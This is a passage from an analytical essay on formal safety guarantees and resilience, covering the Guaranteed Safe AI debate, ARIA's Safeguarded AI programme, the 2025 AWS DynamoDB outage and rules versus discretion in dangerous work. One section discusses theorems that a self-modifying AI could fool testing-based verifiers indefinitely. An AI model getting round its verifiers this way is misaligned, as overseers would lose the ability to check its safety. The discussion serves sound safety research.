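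Ammann answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be true and useful without predicting the exact temperature. She cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, so the designers approximated it with three extra springs, which was good enough for the robot to win some matches against people. But she concedes that nobody had certified how far the springs could differ from the rubber, which a guarantee would require. As a fallback, she proposes monitoring the system in use and switching to a more cautious controller when observations depart from the model. Hatfield-Dodds has objected that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. That seems too quick, because a monitor guards against δ, which the proof does not address.

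The sharpest exchange is about a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for DNA-making machines that carry a proof that they cannot produce anything dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would mean simulating a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Ammann replies that nobody needs to predict the illness, because it would be enough to check each of the virus's proteins against every protein on the surface of a human cell and show that none can get the virus inside. This check would be overcautious and block some useful gene therapies. She admits that even this is beyond current abilities.

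Her version is much easier than a full simulation, but it proves something narrower. Dickson had pointed out that DNA can do harm in other ways, for instance if someone inserts it directly into cells with gene-editing tools, and a check on how viruses enter cells would miss that. Omohundro has since explained that he meant a list of approved sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, with a proof that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers might well manage that proof, but the board would have to judge which sequences are safe.

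Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar but more general complaint that the framework moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to be convinced that the model matches the world, and might do better to study the threats directly. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions, and that in this one they are at least written down where others can inspect them. That is a real advantage, but an assurance case without any proof can also include written assumptions.

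Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a given machine is the one the proof covers. Someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot check at all. Ammann suggests using cryptographic methods to tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that this requires trusting the hardware.

The remaining dispute is mostly about scope. Ammann says that the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. Hatfield-Dodds replies that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to argue that they are needed. This criticism is fair on the evidence so far. Ammann's best response is that many narrow guarantees, above all for critical software, would leave a dangerous AI with fewer things to attack, though this is a more modest aim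 than guaranteeing that the AI itself is safe.

### The British programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann now directs it. Its original thesis, from early 2024, was that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and that showing this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

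The programme has since changed course. ARIA (2025) said in November 2025 that it had abandoned the selection of a team for the machine-learning strand because it now expected many of the capabilities in question to arrive soon by default. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that the £18 million set aside for that strand went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It runs until the end of 2027.

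Its applications will start with cybersecurity, a shift that ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also describes. Ammann points to a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme that tested verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real vehicles. The components withstood sustained attack by hired testers, even on a crewed helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices are to follow if the tools mature. The first results will therefore come from software, where both critics already accept that proofs are useful, and will do little to settle the argument about world models.

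### Whether verified general AI is impossible

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes further in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* and argues that no amount of engineering could make an AI system both fully general and lastingly certifiable as safe. Whether this matters in practice depends on how the paper defines a verifier.

Its basic theorem is that no algorithm can take any program and decide, without ever being wrong or failing to reach a verdict, and in a reasonable time, whether the program's behaviour has some property P, such as being safe. The core of the proof goes back to Henry Rice in 1953. For any program M and input w, one can build a new program that first runs M on w and, if M finishes, then behaves in a way known to have property P. If M runs forever, the new program never produces anything, which is counted here as lacking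 P. (If it counts as having P, the proof works with the roles reversed.) A verifier that could judge the new program would therefore reveal whether M finishes on w, and Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

The theorem is correct, and it applies to railway software as much as to AI. The engineers of the Meteor line in Paris could still prove their program because they needed to verify only one program, not every possible program, and they wrote it to be provable. The theorem does not rule out a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". It also does not rule out a verifier for a single fixed, finite system, as Gumbau Mezquita grants, though checking even one such system can take impractically long in the worst case.

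The paper's newer claim is about systems that rewrite themselves. It proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. It then concludes that lasting certification is possible only once a system has stopped changing its behaviour. This does not follow. Call a program safe if it answers every input with a whole number from 0 to 10. Let each rewrite add 1 to all of a program's answers, except that 9 becomes 0. This rule meets all the conditions of the theorem, and a program that always answers 10 becomes unsafe at the next step. But a program that starts by always answering 0 will move on to 1, and so on up to 9, and then return to 0. It never stops changing, yet a one-line proof shows that it stays safe forever. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting point, but a proof may still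 exist for a carefully chosen one.

According to another result, a self-modifying system can fool any "bounded" verifier forever. A bounded verifier here is one that judges a program only by its behavior on a finite set of inputs and never rejects a program that behaves correctly on all of them, which is how testing works. A proof works on the program itself and can cover infinitely many inputs without running any of them, as interval bounds did for the two-unit network.

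So systems designed for verification do escape the theorems about all possible programs. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the theorem on self-modification need not apply to an AI that may change itself only in a few permitted ways. Another option is to require the AI to supply a proof before each action. The paper accurately describes such measures as sacrifices, because the AI has to forgo safe actions and improvements whenever nobody can find a proof. How much a useful general system would lose this way is an open question that theorems about all possible programs cannot settle.

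### Cheap proofs

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not to help with the harder work of building models and specifications before superintelligence. His prediction about proofs has quickly come true. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude, working with the verification firm Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. Smith (2026) gives the scale in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. By comparison, engineers wrote about 110,000 lines of formal models for the Meteor line. Lines in different languages are not really comparable, but the difference is enormous.

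The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions the processor executes. This takes the compiler out of the trusted computing base, so a bug of the kind testers found in CompCert could not undermine the proofs. The work also exposed bugs that had gone undetected for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 specified entry points into the libraries, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, without crashing, making a memory error or failing a check that its programmers wrote into it.

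"It does not crash" is a convenient specification because it is nearly the same for every program and can be written without knowing what the program is for. But many faults don't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and notes that these rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program that credits the wrong account can exit normally every time. Anthropic tried four ways of finding such bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best, so AI can help here too. But before anyone could prove that a program has no logic bugs, somebody would have to decide what the implicit rules are and write them down.

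As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in what they don't cover. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and wants people to spend their time auditing those. Claude's proofs are about software, whose rules people wrote, so they don't show whether AI can build a trustworthy model of a power grid or a human cell, which Guaranteed Safe AI would need.

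Specifications should become easier to test as proofs take less work to produce. Fonseca and colleagues tried negative testing, which means damaging a program on purpose to see whether it still passes verification. If it does, the specification may have a gap. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet until it found a combination that disabled the filter for repeated requests and still passed. This took 18 attempts on average in one part of the code, 377 in another and 8,015 in a third. AI that can propose sensible changes and repair the proofs to match ought to make such searches routine.

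Someone must still judge whether a reported behaviour is a bug. IronFleet's developers agreed that their specification allowed a server to carry out a request twice, and said they had known this. They did not consider it a bug, because they did not think the property they had set out to prove included exactly-once execution. The researchers counted it as a bug because applications generally rely on each request being carried out exactly once. The developers eventually added a comment to the source code stating what the specification leaves out. A faster prover would not have settled the disagreement, which was about what users of the server are entitled to expect.

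## How people restore a system after a failure nobody planned for

IronFleet's specification left out something its users relied on, and any specification may do the same. When a system fails in a way that no proof excluded and no procedure covers, people have to work out what is wrong and get it running again with whatever they have. Woods's 2018 theory of graceful extensibility is meant to explain why some organisations manage this and others collapse. The long Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage in October 2025 is a good case to apply it to, because Amazon uses formal methods widely and has described the recovery hour by hour.

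### How a system runs out of responses

The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that conditions keep changing. It treats an organisation as a network of units, where a unit may be a person, a team, a piece of software or a whole company. Each unit can handle only a limited range of situations. Some events will fall outside that range however carefully people plan, so every unit needs a way to extend it.

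Woods suggests managing the risk of saturation by comparing the range a unit has left with what present and coming events will require. For example, a fire commander with five of six crews at work has one in reserve. Whether one crew is enough depends on whether the fire is nearly out or about to reach the building next door.

The timing of extra help matters as much as the amount. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, use the term decompensation for a system exhausting its capacity to adapt while disturbances cascade. This usually happens because the disturbances spread faster than people can decide on a response and carry it out. Suppose a fire reaches a new floor every ten minutes and a fresh crew takes fifteen to arrive. A commander who calls for a crew only once a floor is alight will always be at least one floor behind. Woods (2019) takes a practical rule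 from studies of urban firefighting: by the time the need for help is definite, it is too late to ask. Commanders therefore keep crews in reserve and try to avoid "all hands" situations, in which every crew is already committed.

A unit near saturation can reorganise its own work, for instance by dropping less important goals, or it can get help from neighbouring units. Such help depends on what Woods calls reciprocity, where one unit gives up some of its limited time or staff now and trusts that others will do the same for it later. Helping moves the donor closer to its own limit, so a unit that answers only for its own performance targets has little reason to do it. Units can also make things worse for each other while each does its own job well, as when fire crews on opposite sides of a building direct their hoses at one another.

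All of this has to be in place before an unplanned failure, because nobody can train a crew or build trust between departments while responding to one.

Woods sets out the theory as ten "proto-theorems". These are generalisations from case studies of hospitals, space missions, military units and web companies, not proved results like those about door controllers and neural networks. The theory's terms can also be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards, because a system that collapsed can be called saturated and one that recovered can be said to have had adaptive capacity. The theory is more useful where someone can measure how close a unit is to its limit, as is possible in parts of a computer network.

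### How an address came to be empty

At 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by the cloud provider AWS, became unreachable in the northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services there store their own working data in DynamoDB, so they began to fail too. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the end of the event at 2:20 pm the next day. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, later explained the fault in more detail in a conference talk. Kazuya published an automatic transcript of the talk in *AWS re:Invent 2025*.

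The database itself had not broken. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns a numerical address. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which spread requests across many computers. Their details change constantly, so software keeps the directory up to date. One component, the Planner, writes plans listing which load balancers should receive traffic. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply these plans through AWS's DNS service, Route 53. Each copy does the same work in a separate group of data centres, so updates continue if one fails. After applying a plan, an Enactor deletes very old plans so they don't pile up.

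An Enactor checks only once, before it starts applying a plan, that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then applies the plan to DynamoDB's addresses one at a time. If another Enactor is updating an address, the first one waits and tries again. That night one Enactor had to retry several times in a row, which Howard said was very unusual, and it fell far behind.

The table shows the race between two Enactors, A and B. The plan numbers are invented, and so is the rule that clean-up deletes any plan more than three versions older than the one just applied.

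| Step | What happens | Plan in use at the main address |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A picks up plan 2, checks that it is newer than plan 1, and starts work | 1 |
| 2 | A has to keep waiting, while the Planner issues plans 3 to 8 | 1 |
| 3 | B applies plan 8 to every address and begins a clean-up of plans 1 to 4 | 8 |
| 4 | A reaches the main address and applies plan 2, relying on the check it made in step 1 | 2 |
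| 5 | B's clean-up deletes plan 2 | none |

Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two processes acts first. After the last step, anyone who looked up DynamoDB got a valid reply containing no addresses.

The designers had considered that an old plan might overwrite a newer one, but thought this harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not imagined a plan this old. Even the deletion would have caused only a short outage if the next update had succeeded. But every update also wrote a rollback record pointing to the plan most recently in use, so that an operator could return to it in an emergency. After the deletion there was no such plan, and the code could not handle its absence. Because the new plan and the rollback record were written in a single all-or-nothing transaction, the whole update failed, and no Enactor could install plan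 9 or any later plan.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes the blog Surfing Complexity, points out that every mechanism involved was there to improve reliability. Together, these protections against foreseen failures caused one that nobody had foreseen. Running several Enactors guards against the loss of one, and making them take turns keeps the system easier to reason about. The clean-up prevents Route 53 from running out of room, the transactions prevent half-finished updates, and the rollback record makes it quick to undo a bad plan.

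### Repairing the address by hand

The DynamoDB team's pagers went off within minutes, but hundreds of alarms fired, and the engineers needed about fifteen minutes to find the one that identified the cause. Earlier incidents had typically ended with a decision to add another alarm. The plans also had long random identifiers instead of readable names, which made no difference to the software but slowed down tired people comparing records in the middle of the night.

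By 12:38 am the engineers knew that the DNS records were at fault. They had practised for cases where updates could not proceed, but their repair tools relied on the Enactor, which had broken. So they first put in temporary fixes, which by 1:15 had reconnected some internal services and restored key tools. All the DNS records were back at 2:25, and customers reconnected over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the stored empty reply.

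The designers had taken some care to prepare for recovery. Other AWS teams use DynamoDB to keep track of whose turn it is when processes must take turns. The DynamoDB team stored this information in Route 53 instead, because a system for repairing DynamoDB must work when DynamoDB is down. This precaution worked, but the tools failed because they also depended on the Enactor itself. Automation also makes nearly all DNS changes at this scale, so people get little practice at making them by hand, which is a common side effect of automation.

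The engineers knew the cause was a race condition, but not exactly which one, and it could have struck any region at any time. They switched off automatic DNS updates worldwide, finishing at 5:38 am. This left the existing records as they were but meant that capacity could not be added automatically. DynamoDB could do without that for a while because its managers plan capacity weeks or months ahead. This is a good example of reorganising to gain time, since the team gave up a function it could spare to rule out a second failure before it fully understood the first.

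### Twelve more hours

The original fault lasted two hours and 37 minutes, but the event continued for almost twelve more hours. People spent most of that time restoring systems that had been working normally before the event began.

The first manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. The software holds a lease on each server, a temporary claim that it needs DynamoDB to renew every few minutes. Virtual machines already running carried on normally during the outage, but their servers' leases gradually expired, and a server without a lease cannot take on new virtual machines. When DynamoDB came back at 2:25, the software tried to renew the leases of a very large number of servers at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse".

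A system can get stuck like this even when nothing is broken. Suppose the software can set up 100 leases a minute, each attempt expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 servers need a lease. The first 1,000 get one. Every later attempt has expired by the time the software reaches it, so the work on it is wasted and the server rejoins the back of the queue. The queue stays at 4,000, a wait of 40 minutes, and no other server gets a lease. A backlog of 900 servers would have cleared in nine minutes, before any attempt expired. Operators can therefore restore service by emptying the queue and letting the servers back in gradually. In batches of 500, each taking five minutes, the remaining 4,000 would all have leases in 40 minutes.

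The engineers had no established procedure for this, and they moved carefully to avoid causing more damage. They tried several fixes that didn't work. At 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines that ran the leasing software. The restarts emptied those machines' queues, and by 5:28 every server in the region had a lease again.

That success led to another backlog, this time in the system that distributes the network settings new virtual machines need before they can communicate. The system now had hours of delayed changes to send out, and at 6:21 it began to fall behind. Customers could start a machine, but the machine might not be able to connect to anything. The delays returned to normal at 10:36.

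Meanwhile, these half-connected machines disrupted Network Load Balancer, another AWS service, which runs regular health checks and takes failing equipment out of use. Some of the new machines failed a check because their settings had not arrived, passed the next one, and then failed again, so the service kept removing equipment and putting it back. This extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that took whole groups of equipment out of service, much of it healthy. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36 engineers switched off the automatic failover, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 pm.

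The failover worked as its designers intended, and so removed capacity that the rest of the region badly needed. Woods and Branlat describe how people can each act sensibly for their own part of a system and still harm the whole, and the pattern fits software just as well. The engineers could see that the equipment was healthy and the checks were wrong. If a rule had forbidden them from ever disabling a safety mechanism, the errors would have continued. But with the failover off, the service had less protection against a real failure of a group of data centres during those four and a half hours.

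The team behind Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, made a similar trade by delaying less urgent jobs so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first. The customer support website moved to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours. Its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system responded with invalid data instead.

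Howard's talk covers only the DynamoDB part of the outage, so the evidence for the longer part is AWS's own summary, which gives times and actions. A researcher studying adaptation would also want to know how the engineers reached their decisions and which remedies they tried and dropped before 4:14, but the summary includes little about either.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), an article on how the company checks its software, describes metastable failures. In these, an event such as an overload pushes a system into a bad state, and the system does not recover until someone intervenes, for instance by reducing the load below its normal level. According to the article, such failures are one of the most important causes of unavailability in cloud systems. Even very simple systems can fail this way, because a program that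 retries whenever it gets no answer adds to the load when it is already too high.

The collapse of the leasing system fits this definition well, because DynamoDB was working again but the leases did not recover until engineers limited the load. Aleksey Charapko of the University of New Hampshire, who helped identify this class of failure, compared it to a cereal box that a small jolt can knock over but that takes much more effort to stand up again. He said he would not be surprised if the outage was at least partly metastable (Payette, 2025, *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*).

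The empty address also lasted until people repaired it, but reducing the load would not have helped, because the records had reached a state that the code could not correct.

Engineers who use formal methods usually prove two kinds of property about systems of many computers. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "No Enactor ever deletes the plan in use", and a liveness property states that something good eventually does. The Amazon article observes that metastable failures do not fit neatly into either category, perhaps because recovery can depend on rates and waiting times, which the usual models leave out. In the invented lease example, the same program recovers from a backlog of 900 but never from one of 5,000. A model that tracks only the order of steps might well show that every server can eventually get a lease. Amazon increasingly uses simulations to study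 such behaviour, some of them built from its existing formal models, but the article describes the tools as immature and this kind of modelling as resource-intensive.

### What Amazon had checked, and what it had not

Amazon has used formal methods since the early 2010s, and for much more than simulation. Its engineers describe designs in TLA+, a mathematical language, or in P, which looks more like ordinary programming. A program called a model checker then explores the states the model can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property. Teams working on DynamoDB and EC2 have used P this way. When Amazon's storage service S3 moved to a stricter guarantee about reading back newly written data, engineers used P to find several design errors early on. For a few critical parts, such as the language for specifying who may access what, Amazon has gone further and proved properties of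 the code.

The company also uses fault injection, which means deliberately causing errors, delays or crashes to see whether a system handles them. Amazon's shopping site ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024. The article cites a 2014 study by Ding Yuan and colleagues, which found that mishandled minor errors had triggered 92 percent of the catastrophic failures in the systems it examined. Error-handling code rarely runs, so its bugs go unnoticed for longer.

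Neither formal modelling nor testing had covered the faults of 19 October. According to Kazuya's transcript, DynamoDB had many formal models, but none of its DNS management system. Ordinary tests were unlikely to find the race condition because it needed a rare sequence of delays. Howard said a test could run a million times without producing it. AWS already tested EC2 at large scale, but it started building tests of the leasing system's recovery only after the outage.

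### Finding the race afterwards

Within days of the AWS outage, outsiders showed that a small model could expose the race condition. In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) modelled one Planner and two Enactors from AWS's published summary. The model checker, Spin, found a violation after storing about 23,000 states. In its counterexample, the faster Enactor applies plan 4 and starts a clean-up that deletes plans 1 and 2. The slower Enactor then applies plan 3, and the clean-up resumes and deletes plan 3 while it is in use. Younas fixed the model by making the critical steps indivisible, so that no other Enactor could act between them.

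In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, the computer scientist Murat Demirbas describes having ChatGPT translate this model into TLA+. The translation treated everything an Enactor does as a single step, which left out the delay that caused the outage, so the race disappeared. It came back once he split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up. Both versions would have looked reasonable to a reader.

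The obvious objection is that Younas already knew there was a race, which components it involved and roughly how it happened. He acknowledges this, as well as the model's simplified assumptions. He first checked a rather specific property, that the DNS records must remain valid even after an older plan has replaced a newer one. He arrived at the simpler rule that the active plan must never be deleted only when he reread AWS's summary.

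That rule would not have taken much foresight, though. Anyone who writes a program that deletes old things might ask whether it can delete something still in use. Deciding to model this component would have been harder, as would including the clean-up and the possibility of a very long delay in the model. The designers had considered old plans and thought them safe, so they might easily have left out such a delay.

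After the outage, Amazon's engineers used old design documents and code comments to write a TLA+ model, with help from the company's AI assistant, Amazon Q. They found that the original design was correct, but small changes over the years had made the program depart from it and had introduced the race condition. A model checked at the design stage would therefore have passed, as both Howard and Hochstein note.

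The engineers then gave Amazon Q the model and the code that had been running that night and asked it to find the differences. Some were only simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. Amazon Q also misread the logs, identifying a failure at 6:49 UTC as the start of an outage that had begun at 6:48, so people still had to judge its answers. The team had a corrected version by 22 October and installed it in every region by the 28th. The comparison gave them confidence in the correction but did not prove that the code matched the model.

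Amazon already had a tool, PObserve, that compares the logs of a running system with its formal specification. It can detect only behaviour that has occurred, and might not have given any warning here. The first visible sign of trouble would probably have been an old plan replacing a newer one, which the designers had deliberately allowed.

### How far one outage can settle the matter

The outage supports a fairly strong claim for using formal methods to find mistakes about the order of events. Such mistakes are hard to find by testing but easy to find with a model checker, provided that someone writes down the right property and the model still matches the code. Had Amazon kept such a model up to date, it would quite possibly have avoided the whole event, including the twelve hours of secondary failures. But a correct DNS system would not have removed the weakness in the leasing system,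 which some other interruption to DynamoDB could still have exposed.

The recovery supports the case for adaptation, because engineers restored a system for which they had no recovery procedure. But they took almost two hours to find a remedy that is, in outline, a standard one for overload. Better preparation would probably have shortened this considerably, which agrees with Woods's view that the capacity to adapt must exist before a failure. Some of this preparation is technical. AWS plans to limit incoming work according to queue length in its systems for distributing network settings, which amounts to measuring the risk of saturation and acting on it automatically. It will also limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover.

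These changes mostly guard against a repeat of the same outage. Hochstein complains that Howard's talk did not cover how to make the next unfamiliar failure easier to diagnose. That is a little harsh, since Howard did urge engineers to think about what a person will see in the logs at three in the morning. He also asked, with no obvious answer, whether routine DNS updates, which are the majority, should go through slowly and carefully, with a separate fast route for emergencies. With fewer updates that night, the race would never have appeared. But people would rarely use the emergency route, so nobody could be sure it would work when needed.

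A single outage cannot show how often either approach succeeds. Races that a model checker caught before release never become news, and neither do most faults that engineers fix before customers notice. Woods, in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy*, argues that systems are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, and that people prevent some failures by making up for the systems' weaknesses. That may be true, but testing it would require a record of the failures people prevented and of the times when improvisation made matters worse. This outage also suited improvisation, because Amazon's engineers could restart machines, turn customers away and try one remedy after another for hours, none of which the crew of an out-of-control aircraft can do.

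## Rules and discretion in dangerous work

An airline crew with an engine on fire cannot experiment as Amazon's engineers did, so the airline gives them a checklist and makes them practise it. French safety researchers have names for these two approaches, which *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety* (Le Coze and Journé, 2024) translates as rule-based safety and managed safety. Rule-based safety avoids accidents through careful design and compliance with safe procedures. Managed safety relies on skilled people on the spot to handle the unexpected. A formal guarantee is a tool of rule-based safety, though a rather rare one, and managed safety is largely the same thing as adaptive resilience.

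Many rules began as responses to particular accidents. In 1842 a train crash at Meudon, near Paris, started a fire that killed 55 passengers. Many people could not get out because railway staff had locked the carriage doors after departure. The railway later stopped locking them. When the Titanic sank in 1912, it had 20 lifeboats, half of what it needed. The rules then changed so that later steamships carried enough for everyone. Le Coze also observes that safety generally improves in countries that tighten and enforce their safety laws.

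### Three models of safety

*Approaches to Safety* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016) sorts dangerous work into three models. René Amalberti is a French doctor who studied fighter pilots and later headed safety and human factors at the European aviation authorities. The risk ranges in the table come from his earlier book *Navigating Safety* (2013).

| Model | Typical work | Who holds authority | How people train | Risk of a fatal accident |
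|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-adaptive | Deep-sea fishing, combat flying, trauma care | The individual expert | By working beside experts and learning their own limits | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |
| High reliability | Firefighting, merchant shipping, scheduled surgery | The team | By rehearsing flexible routines together | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ultra-safe | Airlines, nuclear power, blood transfusion | Regulators and supervisors | By practising set procedures for normal work and emergencies | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |

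Ultra-adaptive groups often have only two to eight members, who follow a leader more for proven skill than for rank. They have few procedures and many accidents, and they learn largely from survivors' stories. In a high-reliability team, everyone watches for hazards. The team may change a procedure only if the change makes sense to the group and everyone hears about it.

The ultra-safe model depends least on exceptional talent. Staff are interchangeable within their roles, and regulators try to limit the situations staff can face to a finite list of breakdowns, each with its own procedure, much as a design basis lists the events that equipment must be built to handle.

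Safety also varies within each model, by a factor of about ten between the best and worst operators. In deep-sea fishing, the rate of fatal accidents differs by a factor of 4 between French shipowners and by a factor of 9 worldwide. According to industry figures from 2011, there were 0.63 aviation accidents per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African countries, a factor of 12. A fishing company can therefore become much safer without imitating an airline. Vincent and Amalberti think that going further would require changing models, which depends on different working conditions and usually happens only when governments force it.

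The risk ranges are approximate. Amalberti uses oil and gas extraction to illustrate the variation within the high-reliability model, but even the safest wells have 12 deaths per 100,000 workers, slightly worse than the 1 in 10,000 where that model's range begins. The African aviation figure also falls outside the ultra-safe range.

### Fishing skippers in a simulator

Deep-sea fishing is the clearest case of the ultra-adaptive model. In *Articulating the Differences Between Safety and Resilience*, Morel, Amalberti and Chauvin (2008) put 34 male skippers through an interactive simulation of a fishing campaign that made them choose between safety and the catch. Once they had left harbour, the skippers never gave up fishing, even in extreme conditions, whether or not the catch was good. They used a range of expert strategies to reduce the danger while they kept working.

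Real skippers have the same freedom. No authority orders them back to port, even in a force 10 storm, with winds of around 95 kilometres an hour. Despite their skill, about 1 in 1,000 skippers dies at work each year, compared with fewer than 5 in 100,000 workers in most other sectors. Something similar may hold for experts in general. Amalberti, in *Professionals, experts, and super experts*, describes them as role models and life-savers, but says they take more risks and have more accidents than the average person.

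Morel and colleagues conclude that systems run by craftspeople are very resilient because frequent exposure to serious risk maintains their expertise. They warn that skippers might reject ordinary safety measures, or that the measures might create new risks. They leave open whether anyone can design a safe system that keeps its craftsmanship, and with it what they call its native resilience.

This might happen, for example, with a better anti-collision system for high seas and poor visibility. Skippers want one partly because it would give them more freedom to trawl, and a skipper who had one might fish in worse conditions than before. The warning is plausible, but it is an inference from how skippers decide, since the study did not measure what happened to a fleet after it adopted new safety measures. The simulator also left out the danger of drowning, which may have made the skippers bolder,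 and the debt on a boat, which might push a real skipper to take even greater risks.

### What the comparison can say about cause

The risk figures for the three models do not all measure the same thing, so they do not show that rules make dangerous work thousands of times safer. The skippers' risk of death, 1 in 1,000, covers a whole year, while Amalberti's figure for airlines, one death per million passengers who take a flight, covers a single flight. A flight attendant who made 400 flights a year at that risk would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of dying that year, and a skipper's risk is two and a half times as high. The real gap is wider for Western airlines, because they had fewer than one accident per million departures and not every accident is fatal. Still, much of the apparent thousandfold difference between skippers and airlines comes from comparing a year with a single flight.

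Industries also differ in the hazards they face and in their freedom to avoid them. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, authorities grounded aircraft across Europe rather than ask pilots to cope with the ash. Amalberti divides such choices into three plans. Plan A is to refuse the work or wait for better conditions. Plan B is to follow the recommended procedure in suitable conditions. Plan C is to go ahead in unsuitable conditions and improvise where necessary.

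| Plan | Aviation | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| A: refuse or wait | 40% | 5–10% |
| B: follow the procedure | 55% | 40% |
| C: go ahead and improvise | 2–5% | 55% |

These shares look more like an expert's estimates than measurements, but the contrast is surely real. An on-call emergency doctor has to see every patient who comes in, even when exhausted.

A ban on flying through ash is itself a rule, so grounding aircraft seems to be part of the ultra-safe method, and to that extent the comparison seems fair. But this means that much of the method's benefit may come from avoiding danger rather than from following procedures during it, and only some industries can stop work. A hospital, for example, can't delay treating a bleeding patient the way an airline can delay a flight for a week.

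Causation may also run the other way, because people can write detailed procedures only for work that is already stable and well understood. Some operations began as risky experiments and are now routine. Surgical units that perform only cataract or hernia surgery get very consistent results, which Vincent and Amalberti attribute partly to careful selection of patients.

Comparisons within one kind of work are more informative. Amalberti compares hip replacements in Britain and France for patients who also have a condition such as diabetes. British surgeons can usually wait until the diabetes is under control, whereas French patients can go to another surgeon who will operate sooner, so French surgeons take more risks. Complication rates from the two countries would make this a useful test, but Amalberti does not give any.

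The case of fighter pilots is even closer to a natural experiment. The air force expects them to follow the rules strictly in peacetime and to adapt freely in combat. Some pilots keep breaking rules after they come home, and pilots new to a campaign miss opportunities in the first few days because they are out of practice at improvising. This is decent evidence that habits carry over from one setting to the other and that switching between them causes problems. It does not isolate the effect of the rules on safety, because combat also exposes pilots to enemy fire.

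The chemical industry changed its safety model after the 1976 accident at Seveso, Italy, and the European directive that followed in 1982. According to Vincent and Amalberti, the industry became safer but lost some flexibility. They do not separate the effect of the new rules from that of other changes in chemical plants over those years.

The comparison suggests that very low risk requires control over which dangers people meet, and that detailed procedures suit stable conditions. These figures can't show how many skippers' lives an airline-style rule book would save if the boats still went out in storms.

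### Rules that support adaptation and rules that hinder it

Even the most adaptive work depends on some firm rules. Vincent and Amalberti argue that every clinical area needs a core set of procedures that people actually follow, and that deciding which ones belong in it is a critical task for health care. Such rules can make improvisation easier. A trauma team may have to invent a plan for a patient whose injuries fit no protocol, but it can give blood without worrying about the type because the transfusion service works to strict standards. Vincent and Amalberti call such services "islands of reliability" within a more chaotic hospital.

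Rules can also protect the time and staff needed for unexpected work. In many hospitals the same teams carry out planned and emergency surgery on the same day, so emergencies constantly disrupt planned operations and get too little attention. Giving each kind of work its own team lets both teams follow a steadier routine.

Some rules hand out discretion directly, like the London Underground emergency rule that the assistant at Clapham Common apparently did not know.

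People often fail to follow rules because they don't know them, don't understand them, or have too many to follow, or because the rules contradict each other or don't fit an unusual case. Workers also break rules to finish a job in a reasonable time. The psychologist James Reason called these "optimising violations". Amalberti estimates that such everyday violations, which everyone tolerates, may affect up to half of all procedures.

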